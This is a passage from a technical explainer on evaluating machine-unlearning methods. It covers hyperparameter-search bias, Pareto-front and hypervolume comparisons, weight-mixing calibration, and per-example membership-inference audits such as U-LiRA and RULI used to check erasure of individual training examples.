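The four methods are almost tied on the stand-in score, but their judged scores differ by a factor of two. A search that relies on the stand-in could easily miss the setting with the best judged score. Both scores are highest when the model gets nothing right about the forget set. That suits knowledge removal, but for an erasure request it encourages over-unlearning.

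The chosen multipliers can differ widely between searches. For NPO, the TOFU search chose a retain multiplier of 4.1 and a forget multiplier of 0.12, while the search on RWKU, the benchmark of real people, chose 0.63 and 4.76. The ratio of retain to forget multiplier was therefore about 260 times higher on TOFU. The two searches used different models and data, and the RWKU search had only 20 trials of one epoch each, so part of the difference could be noise. Three of the four values are close to the search limits of 0.1 and 5, which suggests that the best ratio might lie outside the range searched.

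Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than it is. An earlier comparison ranked RMU, which pushes representations towards a random point, below several alternatives on TOFU. When *Learning What to Forget* also tuned RMU's target layer and the size of its push, RMU scored 85.9 on the 8-billion-weight model. Only ATWU (91.7) and JensUn (88.3) scored higher, while NPO scored 43.0.

Extra trials lower a method's best attack score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose every setting of a method is equally good, but the attack score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. On average, the lowest of 50 scores will be about 4.5 points below the true value, and the lowest of 5 will be about 2.3 points below. A new method with 50 trials would appear to beat an equally good older method with 5 trials by about 2 points. Rerunning the winning settings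 with new random seeds removes this advantage.

Another mistake is to report results from the same test that guided the search. If a company tries 50 settings and keeps the one that best resists a certain attack, that result is weak evidence that the setting resists other attacks. The final audit should use a different attack and examples that were not used for tuning. Accuracy should also be tested on separate examples. When Shkabrii and colleagues tested NPO and another method on TOFU, both seemed to make the model better than it was before unlearning, because they trained on retained answers that were also in the accuracy test.

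### Comparing methods that strike different balances

If one method forgets more and another keeps more accuracy, comparing one model from each can't show which method is better, because different multipliers might reverse the result. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore compare whole fronts. The search behind PINT's results covered 2,400 settings across eight benchmarks and took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, or about 50 minutes per setting.

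The area under a Pareto front summarises it in one number. Forgetting is scored from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target, which is a retrained model where one exists. Utility is measured as a fraction of the original model's. At each level of forgetting, the height of the front is the best utility among the settings that forget at least that much. With two goals, this area equals the hypervolume, a standard measure that also works with three or more.

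Suppose method A has two settings, one with forgetting of 0.5 and utility of 0.9, and one with 0.9 and 0.6. Method B has a single setting with 0.7 and 0.8. Their areas are

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.69
B: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

A has the larger area, but a company that needs a forgetting score of 0.7 would do better with B, which gives a utility of 0.8 there instead of 0.6. Hypervolume averages over a range of needs, and no single company has all of them. It also can't fall when a researcher adds another setting, so methods tested with more settings have an advantage. In Shkabrii and colleagues' version, the forgetting score is capped at 1, so a model that forgets far more than the retrained one still gets the full score. Lowering the score beyond that point would be better for privacy.

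An area can also hide how hard a benchmark is. On questions about the BBC news articles in MUSE, every method that Shkabrii and colleagues tested lost at least a third of its utility before it answered as poorly as the retrained model.

"Unlearning with control", by Wang and colleagues, describes a method that needs much less computation. It sets each model parameter to a weighted average of its values before and after unlearning. Shifting the average towards the old values restores lost performance but also brings back some of the forgotten material. The researcher adjusts the average for each unlearning method until all the models perform equally well on retained data, then compares how much each has forgotten.

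As an invented example, suppose a model unlearned with gradient ascent keeps 70% of its retained performance and has an extraction strength of 0.02 on the forget set, while one unlearned with NPO keeps 90% and has 0.10. Mixing the gradient-ascent model back to 90% might raise its extraction strength to 0.25, which would make NPO the better method at that level. Wang and colleagues also found NPO better in a real comparison of the two methods. They found that carefully tuned variants of gradient ascent could match many newer methods, and they suspect that some apparent progress comes from forgetting too much or too little.

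*GRU* (2025) applies this calibration at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance and reports that its method improves both gradient ascent and NPO at all three levels. Checking several levels is sensible because the ranking could change between them. But the comparison still favors the method with the lowest extraction strength, and the mixed model is not the one the unlearning method produced. A company that wanted to release a mixed model would have to audit it again, since the old weights may bring back traces of the forget set.

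### Examples that an average hides

Most of the scores above are averages over the forget set, but each person in it has a right to erasure. Suppose a membership attack is right 50% of the time for 90 of the 100 forgotten photographs and 95% of the time for the other 10. Its average accuracy is 54.5%, which looks like a minor leak, but ten people have almost no protection.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The next table shows the average loss over many training runs for two forgotten photographs, one ordinary and one unusual.

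| Photograph | Loss if never trained on | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Unusual | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The unlearning went too far on the ordinary photograph and not far enough on the unusual one. The averages match, so Alon and Dar's gap would be zero. An attacker who applies the same rule to every photograph would also do no better than chance, because both columns contain the same two values.

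An attacker who knows what losses to expect for each photograph does much better. If the losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a loss of 0.38 on the ordinary photograph is about five times as likely after unlearning as it would be if the network had never seen the photograph. For the unusual photograph, the same loss is about five times as likely if the network had never seen it. With a separate threshold of 0.3 for each photograph, the attacker would be right 84% of the time.

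Attacks of this kind come from research on ordinary membership inference. In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues wrote that the basic attack in most unlearning papers was far from the state of the art in privacy research, and they adapted a stronger one called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) to unlearning. Hayes and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024 with U-LiRA. For each example, U-LiRA compares a group of models that trained on the example and then unlearned it with a group that never trained on it. The attacker estimates the distribution of outputs in each group, then checks which distribution better fits the output of the model under attack.

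Hayes and colleagues tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and on the PaLM 2 language model. On both, the per-example attack was much stronger than the usual ones, and it showed that many methods gave less protection than they had appeared to, or none. Vulnerability also varied greatly within the forget set. Some methods made certain forgotten examples safer but others easier to identify. With two of the leading methods at the time, including SCRUB, more than half of the retained examples leaked more after unlearning than before.

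Hayes and colleagues found that examples are unlearned at different rates, which limits what any choice of multiplier can achieve. A setting that is right for one example can be too weak or too strong for another. The order of the training batches also affected which examples ended up exposed. They tried a simple method that gave each example its own stopping point, but it did not improve privacy, probably because all the examples share the same model weights.

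The 2025 paper *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, which criticised tests on randomly chosen examples, introduced another per-example attack called RULI. According to Fu and colleagues, RULI measures both how well the unlearning worked and how much privacy risk remains for each example. They also distinguish attacks used for evaluation from attacks that represent a real threat. An evaluator can give the attacker every advantage, including many extra models, while a realistic outsider may only be able to query the finished model. A company needs to know which kind of result it is reading, because a model that resists a weak outsider may still retain the data, and an attack that succeeds with dozens of extra models may be beyond what the public could do.

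Per-example audits require training dozens of models, some with each example and some without, which is impractical for a company that can't afford to retrain even once. The company could audit smaller models trained on similar data, but the earlier sweeps suggest that settings don't always carry over between models, and leaks may not either. If each model leaves out a different random part of the data, the company can use one set of models to audit many examples, which reduces the computation per example.

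The company with 100 photographs could set a minimum accuracy, choose the multiplier with the smallest loss gap among those that meet it, and repeat the unlearning with several seeds. It could then audit a smaller copy of the system with a per-example attack, checking the most exposed photographs as well as the average. If a few photographs remain easy to identify, retraining would be safer, or a certified method where one is practical. Raising the multiplier for the whole forget set would be wrong because it would push the other photographs into over-unlearning.
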